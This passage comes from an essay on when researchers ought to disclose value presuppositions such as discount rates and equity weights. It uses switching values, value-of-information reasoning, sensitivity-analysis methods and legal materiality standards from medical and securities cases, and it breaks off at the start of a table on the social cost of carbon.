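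HM Treasury requires switching values for the preferred option as a minimum. Its *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) calculates one for an imaginary project, Willow, with benefits of £3,540,000 and costs of £2,958,000, including an initial investment of £2,000,000. Willow stops being worthwhile when that investment grows by £582,000, the difference between its benefits and costs, so the switching value is £2,582,000.

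Inductive risk also has switching values. *A Bayesian decision approach to classify crime scene observations in sharp-force fatalities* is about deciding whether someone who died of stab wounds was murdered. The analysis sets the harm of wrongly calling a suicide a homicide at 1 and raises the harm of the opposite mistake in steps from 1 to 10. Investigators should call the death a suicide only if the second harm is less than the odds of suicide. If the probability of suicide is 80 per cent, the odds are 4 to 1, so the switching value is 4. An investigator who thinks that missing a homicide is five times as bad as the opposite mistake should not call the death a suicide.

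Switching values can also be used when a benefit has no known price. HM Treasury suggests working out how much the benefit would have to be worth for the project to break even, and then using past evidence to explain whether it is likely to be worth that much. The second step is harder for a value presupposition, because past evidence can show how often people use a weight of 1.33 but not whether they should.

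### A second decision

Now suppose the ministry has not yet decided to spend the money. It pays for a programme only if the programme costs at most $40,000 per healthy year. B passes because it costs about $37,600 per healthy year ($5 million divided by 132.9). A fails because it costs $50,000.

The analysts' third value presupposition was that a year with the disease is worth nothing. Both programmes prevent the same disease, so each year without it counted as a gain of one healthy year. Some readers would say that a year with the disease is worth a fifth of a healthy one, which reduces each gain to 0.8. A then gives 80 healthy years and B gives 106.3. B is still ahead, as it would be with any positive multiplier, because the change scales both programmes equally. But B now costs about $47,000 per healthy year, so the ministry should refuse to fund it. The presupposition therefore determines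 whether the ministry funds either programme.

The new decision also changes the result for the discount rate. At 4 per cent, B costs about $45,600 per healthy year and fails. The switching rate is about 3.3 per cent for funding B and 4.5 per cent for preferring it to A. Analysts who don't know which of these decisions their readers face need to test both.

### When the difference is worth a reader's time

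The definition of decision-relevance treats every change in the best option alike, however small the loss from choosing the wrong one. A reader who discounts at 4 per cent and gives A's beneficiaries a weight of 1.1 would value A at 110 and B at 109.5, so the best option changes from B to A. But if they follow the report and choose B, they lose only half a healthy year out of 110, which is hardly enough to justify reading a page of explanation.

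A graded version of the test takes the size of the loss into account. A reader with values v who follows the report's recommendation loses

L(v) = U(d\*(v), v) − U(d\*(v₀), v),

which is the worth of the best option minus the worth of the recommended one, both by the reader's own values. It is zero if the two options are the same and never less than zero. The report's authors don't know who will read it, but they can estimate how common different values are among their readers and take the average, E[L(v)]. Disclosure is due when this expected loss is greater than the cost of reading the disclosure.

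The rule follows from the theory of the value of information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces three versions of that idea. Robert Schlaifer in 1959 measured the value of learning something before a choice as the expected gain in money, Howard Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 as the expected gain in utility, and Ronald Howard in 1967 as the most that someone should pay to learn it. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI), in the second version, is

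EVPI = E[max<sub>d</sub> U(d, v)] − max<sub>d</sub> E[U(d, v)].

The first term is the average result for someone who learns v and then picks the best option for it. The second is the average result for someone who doesn't know v and picks the option that does best on average. *The value of information*, a set of lecture slides, equivalently defines EVPI as the expected loss from the best choice one can make without the information.

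To get from EVPI to the disclosure rule, let v vary from reader to reader. Readers know their own values, but without disclosure they don't know which option the study's results support under those values. They therefore follow the report's recommendation, and the second term becomes E[U(d\*(v₀), v)]. The expected loss is EVPI plus any average loss from recommending an option other than the best single one for readers as a group. Under Howard's version, authors should include the disclosure if readers would be willing to spend more time on it than it takes to read.

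Suppose one reader in ten discounts at 4 per cent and uses a weight of 1.25, and the other nine share the analysts' values. That one reader loses 125 − 109.5 = 15.5 healthy years by following the report, so the expected loss is 1.55 healthy years, or about $62,000 at $40,000 per healthy year. An official who decides for the ministry should therefore spend two minutes reading a paragraph about the two presuppositions. For a voter with one chance in a million of affecting the decision, the expected loss is only about six cents, so the voter can skip the paragraph.

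If nine readers in ten had the unusual values, the expected loss would be 13.9 healthy years, but the EVPI would be only 3.3. The other 10.6 would come from recommending an option that suits few readers. In that case the authors should probably change the recommendation as well as disclose the values behind it.

The strict test is a special case of the graded one, in which reading takes no effort. Goda and Yamada point out that the expected value of perfect knowledge of an uncertain input is zero exactly when, with probability one, that knowledge would not change which option is best. Likewise, the expected loss from acting on v₀ is zero exactly when virtually no reader has values that favour another option.

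Goda and Yamada also introduce a "decision switching probability", the chance that learning an input would change the best option. For disclosure, this would be the share of readers who should choose differently. They describe two inputs that are about equally valuable to know, although the first has a 16 per cent chance of changing the decision and the second a 0.13 per cent chance. The second is as valuable because the gain is much larger when the decision does change. An author who disclosed only what would switch many readers would therefore omit the second, even though the expected loss from omitting it is about as large as from omitting the first.

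Close calls need the most disclosure. Bickel, in *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information*, cites a proof about choices between accepting and rejecting something. If all the possible outcomes shift up or down together, perfect information is worth most when the two options look equally good. B's cost of $37,600 is close to the ministry's limit of $40,000, so readers who don't know the values behind the verdict on B could easily be wrong to accept it.

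The graded version requires knowing how priorities and attitudes to risk are distributed among readers, which authors rarely know. Ioannidis and Garber (2011), in *Individualized Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, note that a treatment with one published cost-effectiveness ratio can be good value for some people and poor value for others, because people differ in these respects. Averaging also presupposes that different readers' losses are on the same scale. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, in a book on moral uncertainty, distinguish moral theories that only rank options from theories that also measure how much better one option is than another, and ask when two theories of the second kind can share a scale. If a reader's values only rank A above B, the loss from a wrong choice can't be measured, and only the strict test applies.

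### Changing one thing at a time

In the two-programme example, a researcher who raised the discount rate and the weight separately, holding the other at its original value, would report that neither matters. The two switching values would also mislead a reader who uses a discount rate of 4 per cent and a weight of 1.25. They would see that both figures are below the switching values of 4.5 per cent and 1.33, and would support B, although A is better by their own values.

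Statisticians' standard criticism of this one-at-a-time method is that it explores few of the possible combinations of assumptions. Saltelli and Annoni (2010) proved this geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, and Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) explain it with a cube in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. Each dimension of the cube is the range of one assumption, and the centre represents the study's own values. An analyst who moves one assumption at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the tested points lie within a ball that just fits inside the cube and fills about half of it. With ten assumptions, the equivalent ball fills a quarter of one per cent of the equivalent cube. Even these fractions overstate how much the method explores, because the analyst tests only a few lines within the ball.

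Untested combinations of assumptions can matter because assumptions sometimes interact, so that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) gives the everyday example of revenue, which is price multiplied by quantity. In UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), Saltelli mentions a chemical reaction that may explode only with a particular combination of inputs.

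Saltelli and colleagues accept the one-at-a-time method for models known to be linear, where effects add up. This exception is risky for decisions, because two changes can reverse a decision together when neither does so alone, even if they don't interact. In the two-programme example, B leads by 32.9 healthy years. The higher discount rate takes 23.4 from B, and the weight adds 25 to A. Neither change closes the gap alone, but the combined 48.4 puts A ahead. Similarly, HM Treasury's Willow project is still worth £432,000 if equipment costs are 40 per cent higher than expected and, by the same arithmetic, £82,000 if the initial investment overruns by 25 per cent. If both happen, it loses £68,000. When effects add up, researchers can test changes one at a time, provided they also sum the effects and check whether the total changes the decision.

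Two entries on the list may also be the same value used in different calculations. *The Green Book* calculates the weight for a group by dividing the national median income by the group's median income and raising the result to the power of 1.3. The exponent measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. Economists use the same quantity in discount rates. They multiply it by expected income growth and add the result to a base rate, because people will gain less from an extra pound when they are richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 for this quantity and uses 1.0, although *The Green Book* uses 1.3 for its weights.

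Suppose the health ministry applies both formulas to healthy years, with a base rate of 1 per cent and income growth of 2 per cent a year, and that A's beneficiaries have a median income 16 per cent below the national one. With an exponent of 1.0, the discount rate is 3 per cent and the weight is 1.19, so B scores 132.9 and A scores 119. With an exponent of 1.5, the rate is 4 per cent and the weight is 1.30, so A scores about 130 and B scores 109.5. The ranking changes at an exponent of about 1.2, well inside the range of published estimates. An analyst who started from an exponent of 1.0 and tested the rate and the weight separately would have disclosed the rate but dismissed the weight, because raising the weight alone to 1.30 leaves B ahead by 132.9 to about 130. Readers would not have learned that both numbers depend on a single judgment, or that this judgment determines which programme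 is better.

The one-at-a-time method is still normal practice. Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed 131 papers on valuing investments that managers can delay, expand or abandon. Of these, 66 per cent used the one-at-a-time method, and only four papers varied everything together. Official advice has had little effect. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC 2010) quoted guidelines from January 2009 under which analysts should explore how key parameters interact, but noted that most of the sensitivity analyses it met changed one factor at a time.

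Saltelli and colleagues offer several explanations for why analysts change one input at a time. If only one input changes, the analyst knows what caused the change in the result. Analysts also trust their central values and prefer to stay close to them, and models crash more often when many inputs change at once. An honest analysis may also show that a project could bring either large gains or large losses, which its sponsor doesn't want to hear.

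### What a wider search costs

For many studies, one extra run can show whether the presuppositions could change the recommendation. The researcher sets every presupposition at once to the end of its range that is worst for the recommended option. In the example, this means a rate of 4 per cent and a weight of 1.25, and A wins. If B had still won, no combination within the ranges could have put A ahead, provided that each change pushes the comparison in the same direction whatever the other values are. With more than two options, the researcher needs one such run for each rival. If the worst case does change the best option, the researcher can find out which presuppositions the change requires by returning each one to the study's value while the others stay at their worst-case values. A presupposition counts as decision-relevant if returning it makes the original option best again.

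The shortcut fails for choices that have no order, such as three rival definitions of well-being, and for presuppositions that help an option in some circumstances and harm it in others. The researcher could then test presuppositions in pairs. Twenty presuppositions form 190 pairs, and the 65 value-laden decisions in Finkel's catalogue form 2,080. Kozlova and Yeomans note that pairwise testing soon becomes impractical and still misses effects that require three changes at once. Testing larger groups is even less practical. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) points out that the number of groups grows exponentially and that the results are hard to plot or interpret.

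Analysts can start with screening, which takes less computation. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes it as a preliminary ranking of the inputs by influence, done before any more precise analysis. The Morris method, a widely used version, repeats the one-at-a-time test from many different starting points. With ten starting points and 20 presuppositions, that takes 210 runs. If a change has a large effect from one starting point and none from another, the presupposition interacts with another input. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) rates the method's computational demands as medium and confirms that it can detect interactions, which simple one-at-a-time testing can't.

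A full analysis varies all the inputs at random and measures how much of the variation in the result comes from each input, alone and in combination with others. According to *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018), an efficient design needs N(n + 2) runs for n inputs and a basic sample of size N. For 20 presuppositions and a sample of 1,000, that is 22,000 runs, or about six hours at one run a second. A brute-force calculation for every group of inputs, with 1,000 samples in each of its two loops, would take more than a trillion runs, or about 33,000 years at the same speed.

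Some models are much slower than that. *Intensive Case Finding and Isoniazid Preventative Therapy in HIV Infected Individuals*, an economic study of preventing tuberculosis in Africa, ran its model 10,000 times for each strategy, with 10,000 simulated patients in every run. When full runs take too long, analysts can fit a simple approximation, called a surrogate or metamodel, to a limited number of them and test that instead. The answer then depends on how accurate the approximation is, and errors matter most near a switching value.

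The disclosure test depends on whether a presupposition changes the decision, whereas these methods measure how much it changes a number. A presupposition that could raise B from 133 to 400 healthy years but never lower it would account for most of the variation, yet it would never give the ministry a reason to prefer A. Goda and Yamada make the same point about decisions in general. Kozlova and Yeomans describe Monte Carlo filtering, which suits the purpose better. The researcher sorts the random runs into two groups, one where the original option is best and one where another option is, and compares the presuppositions in the two groups. In the example, the runs where A is best would have higher discount rates and higher weights than the rest. The sorting uses runs that the researcher already has, so it takes almost no extra work.

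Random runs can miss a small region. If A won in only one combination out of 10,000, a thousand runs would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including it. Missing it matters if any readers hold those values. When analysts draw discount rates at random for a sensitivity analysis, the distribution usually represents their uncertainty about the true figure. For a value presupposition, the distribution can represent the spread of opinion among readers, which the graded test requires, or it can simply be a way of searching the range, which is enough for the strict test.

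### How the range decides the result

If the range of reasonable values is unlimited, nearly every presupposition is decision-relevant. Any weight above 1.33 puts A ahead, so if every weight counts as reasonable, the report must disclose the weight. The same is true of every presupposition that trades one good thing against another, unless the recommended option is at least as good as its rivals in every respect. The report would then have to disclose most of Finkel's 65. If the range is too narrow, no presupposition counts as relevant, so the report discloses none.

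Between these extremes, whoever sets the range can choose the outcome. The analysts must disclose the weight on its own account if weights up to 1.4 are reasonable, but not if the limit is 1.25. Saltelli and colleagues, following the economist Edward Leamer, warn that analysts may "massage" the ranges of uncertain inputs until they get the result they want. They recommend that auditors check for this. Next year's prices may show that an analyst understated the uncertainty about a fuel price, but no such evidence will show that the range for a weight was too narrow, because which weights are reasonable depends on whose values should count.

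Combining separate ranges can also mislead. If discount rates from 3 to 4 per cent are combined with weights from 1 to 1.25, the test treats every pair of values as reasonable. But perhaps nobody who uses a weight of 1.25 would also discount at 4 per cent, because the people who care most about the poor also care most about future generations. In that case, the switch to A would be an artefact of combining the ranges. Alternatively, a high weight and a high rate may go together, as they do when both come from the same exponent. Researchers therefore have to consider which combinations are reasonable, as well as which individual values are.

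The analysts can avoid some of this by publishing the boundary between the options and letting readers check which side their own values fall on. A is the better programme whenever its weight is greater than 2.4 / (1 + r)<sup>20</sup>, which is 1.33 at a discount rate of 3 per cent, 1.21 at 3.5 per cent and 1.10 at 4 per cent. A reader who uses 4 per cent and a weight of 1.25 can see that they should prefer A, which they could not tell from the two separate switching values. Few readers could use such a boundary for 20 presuppositions, but it works well for two, and the analysts do not have to decide who is reasonable.

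### Presuppositions that nobody has listed

A presupposition missing from the list keeps the same value in every run. A researcher who varies 20 presuppositions across 22,000 runs therefore doesn't learn whether changing a twenty-first would change the result, and the number of runs may make the analysis look more thorough than it is.

Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests how much a single list can miss. Six AI analysts, four following a structured procedure and two working more freely, flagged 55 findings that a different analytical choice might seriously affect. Of these, 41 were each flagged by only one analyst. Some of this disagreement reflects false alarms, since a medical expert who examined ten of the flagged cases confirmed none of them outright. But if the six had noticed the same choices and judged them the same way, their results would have overlapped far more. A study's authors,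 who have only their own list, cannot make this comparison to find what they may have missed.

One remedy is to have several people draw up lists independently. A catalogue such as Finkel's can remind them of choices they might miss, and people who disagree with the study's researchers will notice different things. Another method is to have someone answer the research question from scratch. Liu and colleagues had AI agents do this and used the resulting reports as a further source when they listed the choices in each paper. Wherever an independent analyst does something differently, the original researchers made a choice, even if they didn't realize it. These methods need little computing, but they do take people's time.

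Two independent lists also allow a rough estimate of how many presuppositions are still missing, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one person lists 20 presuppositions, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's items, so they probably found about half of all the presuppositions, which puts the total at about 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing from both. The estimate assumes that one person's oversights are unrelated to the other's. Two toxicologists who learned their methods from the same textbook will produce nearly identical lists, so the estimated number missing will be close to zero even if both overlooked many.

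## Whose decision and whose values the test should use

Researchers cannot run the test until someone has named a decision-maker, a decision and a range of acceptable values. The toxicologists set their limit by dividing the rats' dose of 50 milligrams by a safety factor. A town whose heaviest drinkers get 0.2 milligrams therefore exceeds the limit at any factor above 250, and one whose heaviest drinkers get 0.02 milligrams exceeds it only at factors above 2,500. If the toxicologists used a factor of 100 and reasonable factors run from 10 to 1,000, the choice of factor is decision-relevant for the first town but not for the second. The choice would be relevant for neither town if the range stopped at 200, and for both if it extended to 10,000.

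Experiments on rats can't settle which town or which range to use. Anyone who leaves factors above 1,000 out of the range has decided that people who want that much protection are asking for too much. Testing the report for the town council, and not for the workers who make the chemical, also puts one group's decision first.

### The circularity objection

One objection is that researchers need value presuppositions to run the test, even though they are supposed to use the test to decide which ones to disclose. Douglas's complaint that calling an uncertainty unimportant is always a moral judgment supports this objection.

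The test leads to a regress. Researchers must first choose a user of the finding, such as a council, along with a decision and a range of values. These choices are value presuppositions too, and to find out whether they need disclosing, researchers would have to run a second test, with its own users and range, and then a third. The test isn't viciously circular, because researchers can make these choices without knowing its result.

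Researchers can stop the regress by disclosing the test's inputs without testing them. This takes little effort because there are only three inputs, however many choices went into the study. The toxicologists could write that they looked for assumptions that would change whether a town council should filter its water, and that they tried safety factors from 10 to 1,000. They would not have to defend that range, since disclosing an assumption does not require defending it. A factory worker who read this disclosure would learn that the toxicologists had not checked the assumptions with workers in mind, and that an assumption left out of the report might still matter to workers.

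So the circularity calls for a second, shorter disclosure but doesn't invalidate the test. Even with that disclosure, the worker knows only that workers were left out of the test, not what the result would have been for them. The disclosed range may also be a bad one, since toxicologists who stopped at 200 to please the manufacturer could print "100 to 200" and comply. They can reduce the problem by running the test for several plausible users and ranges, because a presupposition that is relevant for all of them needs disclosing whichever is right. Whether the other presuppositions need disclosing still depends on whose decision and whose values the toxicologists pick.

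### What doctors must tell patients

Courts have spent decades on the similar question of which risks doctors must disclose. Doctors must disclose a risk if it is material, which roughly means that it would matter to the person deciding. In February 1959, a neurosurgeon named William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old clerk with back pain, without telling him that about one in a hundred such operations leads to paralysis. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Spence later testified that the risk was very slight and that telling patients about it was bad practice because it might scare them away from surgery they needed.

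Most American courts that had considered whether a doctor should have told a patient about a risk asked whether local doctors customarily mentioned it. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court for Washington, D.C., rejected that approach. The judges doubted that any such custom existed, since patients differ so much, and they suspected that doctors called as witnesses would just describe what they would do. More fundamentally, the duty to disclose exists so that patients can decide, and letting doctors set its limits would defeat that purpose.

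A custom standard for research would have toxicologists disclose whatever toxicologists usually disclose. They could look up what is customary, but customs conflict. Schroeder notes that the official US report on causes of death treats cancer as a single category, while the Global Burden of Disease Study splits it by site. A custom can also be to leave something out. Health economists have discussed for decades how to give weight to equality, yet Schroeder knows of only one major general-purpose study that adjusted its results for inequality, a World Health Organization report from 2000. An analyst who followed custom would therefore never need to tell a minister that the figures ignore who gets the benefits.

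The D.C. Circuit also refused to require "full" disclosure, which would ask too much of doctors and do little for patients. It required doctors to mention a risk if a reasonable patient, in circumstances the doctor knew or should have known about, would probably give it weight, alone or as part of a "cluster of risks". It judged doctors by what they could have foreseen, because they can't be expected to guess everything a patient might care about. Doctors may leave out risks that people of ordinary sophistication already know about, such as the risk of infection in any operation.

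For the toxicologists' report, this means imagining a reasonable council in a town with polluted water. The council would want to know about the safety factor if the residents who drank the most water took in 0.2 milligrams. The word "cluster" is also useful because the health ministry's analysts would then have to disclose the discount rate and the weight for poorer patients, which changed the best option only in combination.

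The UK Supreme Court went further in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Because the patient had diabetes, there was a 9 to 10 per cent chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her. The obstetrician's policy was not to mention this risk because most women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and lack of oxygen caused a catastrophic injury.

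The judges held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. They took the second part from an Australian case about a woman, already blind in one eye, whose operation put the sight of the other at risk. They also objected that the professional standard allows differences between doctors that come from how much respect each doctor thinks patients deserve rather than from medical science. One of the judges, Lady Hale, added that a patient may weigh natural birth against a caesarean by her own values, whatever doctors think.

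A researcher can apply the second part of this standard only to readers they know something about. If the health ministry commissioned the study and has said it especially cares about poorer patients, the analysts must show what happens when those patients' gains get extra weight, even if most ministries wouldn't ask for this. A researcher writing a journal article usually has no such reader. But "should know" still applies to a researcher who could easily have asked the likely users what they care about.

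*Montgomery* also shows that the result of the test can depend on how someone describes the thing to be disclosed. The Scottish courts had asked whether the patient would have chosen a caesarean if she had known of the very small risk of grave injury to the baby, and they concluded that she would not. The Supreme Court asked how she would have reacted to the 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, which is an emergency for the mother too, and concluded that she would probably have had the caesarean. Researchers can also choose how to describe an assumption. "We used a discount rate of 3 per cent" may look harmless to readers who would question "we assumed that extra income matters only a little less to people as they get richer", although that assumption can determine the discount rate.

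### The reasonable investor

Company law has to deal with documents that, like reports of scientific studies, go to thousands of strangers. The U.S. Supreme Court case *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) arose when National Industries, which owned 34 per cent of TSC, proposed to buy all of TSC's assets. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. A shareholder sued because the statement did not disclose, among other things, that National's president was also chairman of TSC's board.

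The appeals court had ruled that companies must disclose every fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because managers who feared being sued over any omission would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", and shareholders would make worse decisions. The Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote.

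Intemann's norm for science communicators covers assumptions that might reasonably make a foreseeable difference, and "might" is the word the Court rejected. Intemann's choice is partly defensible, because the Court was worried about defensive disclosure by people facing large damages, and hardly anyone sues a toxicologist for omitting a value presupposition. But trivia takes as much of a reader's time whether the author included it out of fear or out of scruple. A typical study has dozens of presuppositions, and "might" could require disclosing most of them. A reasonable compromise would be to apply the "would" standard to the summary and the "might" standard to an appendix.

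The Court also judged each omission against the "total mix" of information that shareholders already had. They knew from the statement that National owned 34 per cent of TSC and had nominated five of its ten directors, so it was not obvious that the chairmanship added much to what they knew about National's influence. Similarly, an engineer who learns the rats' dose and the safety factor from a report can work out the limit under another factor. A sentence saying that a factor of 1,000 would put the town over the limit therefore adds little for the engineer, but much more for a resident who doesn't know that other factors are in use.

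In one respect, both American courts required more disclosure than a test of decision-relevance would. A shareholder does not have to show that the omitted fact would have changed a reasonable person's vote, only that it would have carried real weight in deciding. In *Canterbury*, a court considers whether disclosure would have changed the decision only later, when it asks whether the doctor's silence caused the harm. The patient wins damages only if a prudent person who knew the risk would have refused the operation. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that nobody can establish with certainty how shareholders would have voted, whereas analysts with a model can compute whether the best option changes for given values. The broader standard still has some merit. The ministry's two programmes swap rank at a discount rate of 4.5 per cent, and a minister would probably want to know this even if 4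 per cent is the highest rate anyone reasonable uses.

### Policy-makers and the public

Schroeder starts from the medical rule, under which scientists would serve the policy-maker's considered and informed values, and then revises it. A patient mostly decides for herself, whereas a minister decides for other people. Requiring values to be informed already excludes some apparent ones. If a patient refuses a flu vaccine because she thinks flu is no worse than a cold, the doctor should correct the mistake before treating the refusal as a matter of values. Likewise, a researcher need not widen the range to include a safety factor that someone favours only because they have misread the rat study.

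The first revision adds other people's values to the test. Policy-makers have to explain themselves to colleagues and act on behalf of the public, so they need information relevant to the values of both. Covering everyone's values would take thousands of versions of the same results. When that isn't feasible, Schroeder would favour the values most common among the public and policy-makers, perhaps with extra weight for people whose voices have been marginalised or excluded.

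The second revision deals with a group of policy-makers, many of whom are racist. An epidemiologist could help them by dividing the map according to the inhabitants' race or by flagging diseases that are more common in one race. Schroeder thinks the epidemiologist should not, and compares the case to medicine. Bioethicists generally let doctors refuse to take part in a procedure that is wrong enough, though they disagree about how wrong it must be. In politics, whether a scientist may refuse to help depends on which values can legitimately guide public decisions. A government may fund a jazz festival because most people prefer jazz to opera, and an economist who loves opera should not slant the figures against it. But a government may not favor white citizens over black citizens, even if most people care more about white citizens' welfare, so a scientist who declines to help it do so obstructs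 no legitimate aim.

On this view, the test excludes racist values from the range of alternatives it considers. Analysts who count everyone's health equally then don't have to disclose this merely because a racist would have chosen a different programme. But the exclusion applies only to the alternatives, so the study's own presuppositions may still need disclosing. If the analysts had priced sick leave at each patient's wage, and one race earned less, counting everyone's days equally would be a reasonable alternative. They would then have to disclose the effect of using wages if it changed the decision.

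Schroeder's case is simpler than most real ones because it stipulates that nobody wants the racial breakdown for a good purpose. A ministry that hopes to close a racial health gap needs the same figures that a racist official would want, and both will read a public report. If the test excludes the official's values, the official's wishes create no duty to include the breakdown, but the ministry's need still does. The test can't determine whether the danger of misuse outweighs that need.

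Favouring common values causes another problem when only a minority would decide differently. Suppose the council leaves the water unfiltered at 0.2 milligrams, so each household must choose between tap water and bottled water. Of every hundred households, 98 are content with a safety factor of 100, and two would want 1,000. If the toxicologists serve only the common view, they will leave out the result for 1,000. Disclosing it could improve only the two households' decisions, since the other 98 would drink the tap water either way. Schroeder's preference for common values applies only when serving everyone is infeasible, and here the toxicologists could serve everyone by adding one sentence.

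Giving extra weight to ignored residents makes better sense when two disclosures compete for the same line of a summary. Suppose one would change the decisions of 600 residents, and the other would change the decisions of 200 residents whom the council has long ignored. If everyone counts equally and would lose equally by not knowing, the first should get the line. The second should get it if each of the 200 would lose more than three times as much as each of the 600, or if each counts more than three times as much. Schroeder suggests that an egalitarian view of democracy might justify some extra weight but does not say how much. Whoever chooses the weight makes another value judgment, which they should include in the short disclosure about how they ran the test.

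Schroeder presents the revised rule as unfinished. It gives no clear guidance when policy-makers and the public want different things, or when there is no fact about what people would think on reflection. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, adds that the public's values may not be the ethically best ones, and that decision theory doesn't determine which of the two to use. The mathematics of the test works equally well with either set of values.

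### Uses that nobody foresaw

All of this assumes that researchers know, at least roughly, what people will do with their finding. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists generally can't know this. He was replying to Rudner, who held that scientists must weigh the harm of a mistake when they accept a hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis that a batch of vaccine contains no active polio virus doesn't specify whether the vaccine will be given to children or to pet monkeys.

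Suppose the evidence makes it 95 per cent probable that the batch is safe. The doctor might need 99.9 per cent and the vet only 80, because a mistake would be much worse with children. In that case the vet should use the batch and the doctor should not. A scientist would therefore mislead the doctor by accepting the hypothesis and the vet by rejecting it. Applying the strictest standard to everybody doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away good vaccine. The difficulty is worse for scientific laws, since people rely on them in many different choices, and the consequences of a mistake vary widely.

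Even a single use can be too broad a category. Winsberg points out that a wrong verdict on a belt buckle has different consequences if someone wears the belt to class than if they wear it up a mountain.

This is why Jeffrey wanted scientists to report only probabilities, or else to make a separate judgment for each use. Someone deciding what to disclose has the same two options. The toxicologists could publish the rats' dose and tell readers to divide it by whatever factor they think right, which would serve any town, including one the toxicologists have never heard of. But this works only for presuppositions that enter by simple arithmetic at the end. If a reader thinks the toxicologists demanded too much evidence before counting a liver as damaged, dividing the dose won't correct for that, and someone has to re-examine the slides.

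Intemann's limit to foreseeable differences offers a partial reply. Authors would answer only for uses they could have anticipated, much as the D.C. Circuit judged doctors by what they could have foreseen. Authors can easily anticipate the doctor and the vet for a polio vaccine, and councils and factory workers for a report on a chemical. The limit therefore works reasonably well for research with an obvious practical use, but a basic result in genetics may eventually affect many decisions, few of which were foreseeable.

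The limit is fair as a rule about blame, but it does not help readers whom nobody foresaw, and they may not realise that they are in this position. If a report does not mention a presupposition, the authors may have tested it and found it irrelevant, or it may matter only for a decision they never considered. Readers cannot tell which unless the authors have listed the decisions they considered.

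### A version for each reader

Jeffrey's second option, a separate judgment for each use, would mean tailoring the disclosure. Schroeder calls separate reports the obvious and most desirable solution when policy-makers face different decisions. A page for the council could give the safety factor at which the town should start filtering. A page for the workers could give the risk of liver disease as 1 or 2 in 100,000, without saying that it doubles. Neither group would have to read what matters only to the other. If separate reports are impossible, Schroeder would again use democratic considerations to decide whose needs come first.

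Tailoring a finding to its audience can conflict with other aims. *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty* (2014) treats relevance to the audience as one of five principles, alongside honesty, precision, openness about process and clarity about uncertainty, some of which scientists may have to trade against one another. Readers who compare their versions may also suspect that the authors told each group what it wanted to hear. Schroeder answers that the version should depend on the evidence and the audience, never on the scientist. Two toxicologists with the same evidence, writing for the same council, should produce roughly the same page. Authors could also publish all the versions together, so anyone could check that the council's page and the workers' page use the same counts.

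Researchers still need to find out what each audience values. Doctors can talk with their patients, and the judges in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* regarded this as essential, because a doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information". Some philosophers want the users of research to brief scientists in advance on their values, including how they feel about different kinds of error. Winsberg thinks such briefs can't work, because the values that matter are numerical preferences over every possible outcome, and people can hardly work out their own, let alone write them down for a stranger. That is a strong objection to a brief meant to guide every choice in a study, but a brief for the disclosure test needs much less. The toxicologists only have to ask whether anyone on the council would favour a factor above 250.

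### Who judges what is material

A paper's authors will be the first to decide what a reasonable reader would want. Legal disclosure standards have not removed this kind of discretion. LSU Law's guide *Reasonable-Person Standard* calls the standard "hardly less ambiguous" than the medical custom it replaced, though it credits the newer standard with getting doctors to talk to patients more fully. Company lawyers still have to decide what is material under the 1976 rule, and *The Loneliness of Making the Materiality Decision* (2021), a blog post from the law firm Perkins Coie, describes one of them realising that nobody else will do it.

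The obstetrician in *Montgomery* knew that the risk was material, and she withheld it because women who knew about it would choose differently. Researchers who believe strongly in their recommendation face the same temptation, especially over the presuppositions that pass the test. A researcher who sincerely thinks that the ministry should fund Programme B will find it easy to regard a weight of 1.25 as slightly unreasonable.

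Courts restrain this discretion by reviewing it afterwards. A jury, not Spence, was to decide whether his silence was reasonable. The U.S. Supreme Court likewise left most questions of materiality to whoever decides the facts at trial. It also held that doubts about whether an omitted fact was critical should favour the shareholders, partly because management controls what goes into the statement. Research has peer reviewers, but they usually share the authors' training, and readers have no one to appeal to. Authors could choose to resolve doubts in favour of disclosure, and they could specify the users, the decisions and the range before they see which presuppositions matter.

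The toxicologists could also leave part of the judgment to residents. The D.C. Circuit held that patients need experts to establish a treatment's risks, but not to show that a risk would matter to someone deciding whether to have the treatment. Similarly, the toxicologists would work out that the town is over the limit at any factor above 250, and a few residents would say whether they want the summary to say so.

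## What the test has found on real studies

US regulators have for years published the social cost of carbon under several values of an ethical parameter, the discount rate. The social cost of carbon is the net harm, in dollars, from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide in a given year. Officials used it to judge whether a regulation that cuts emissions was worth its cost. The estimate depends heavily on the discount rate because much of the harm comes decades or centuries after the emission.

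### The price of a ton of carbon dioxide

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) last updated its figures in November 2023. EPA (2023) used three discount rates and three models of the damage that warming does, and averaged the results of the models at each rate. For a ton emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars, it obtained these figures:

| Discount rate in the near term | Average estimate | Range across the damage models |
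|---|---|---|
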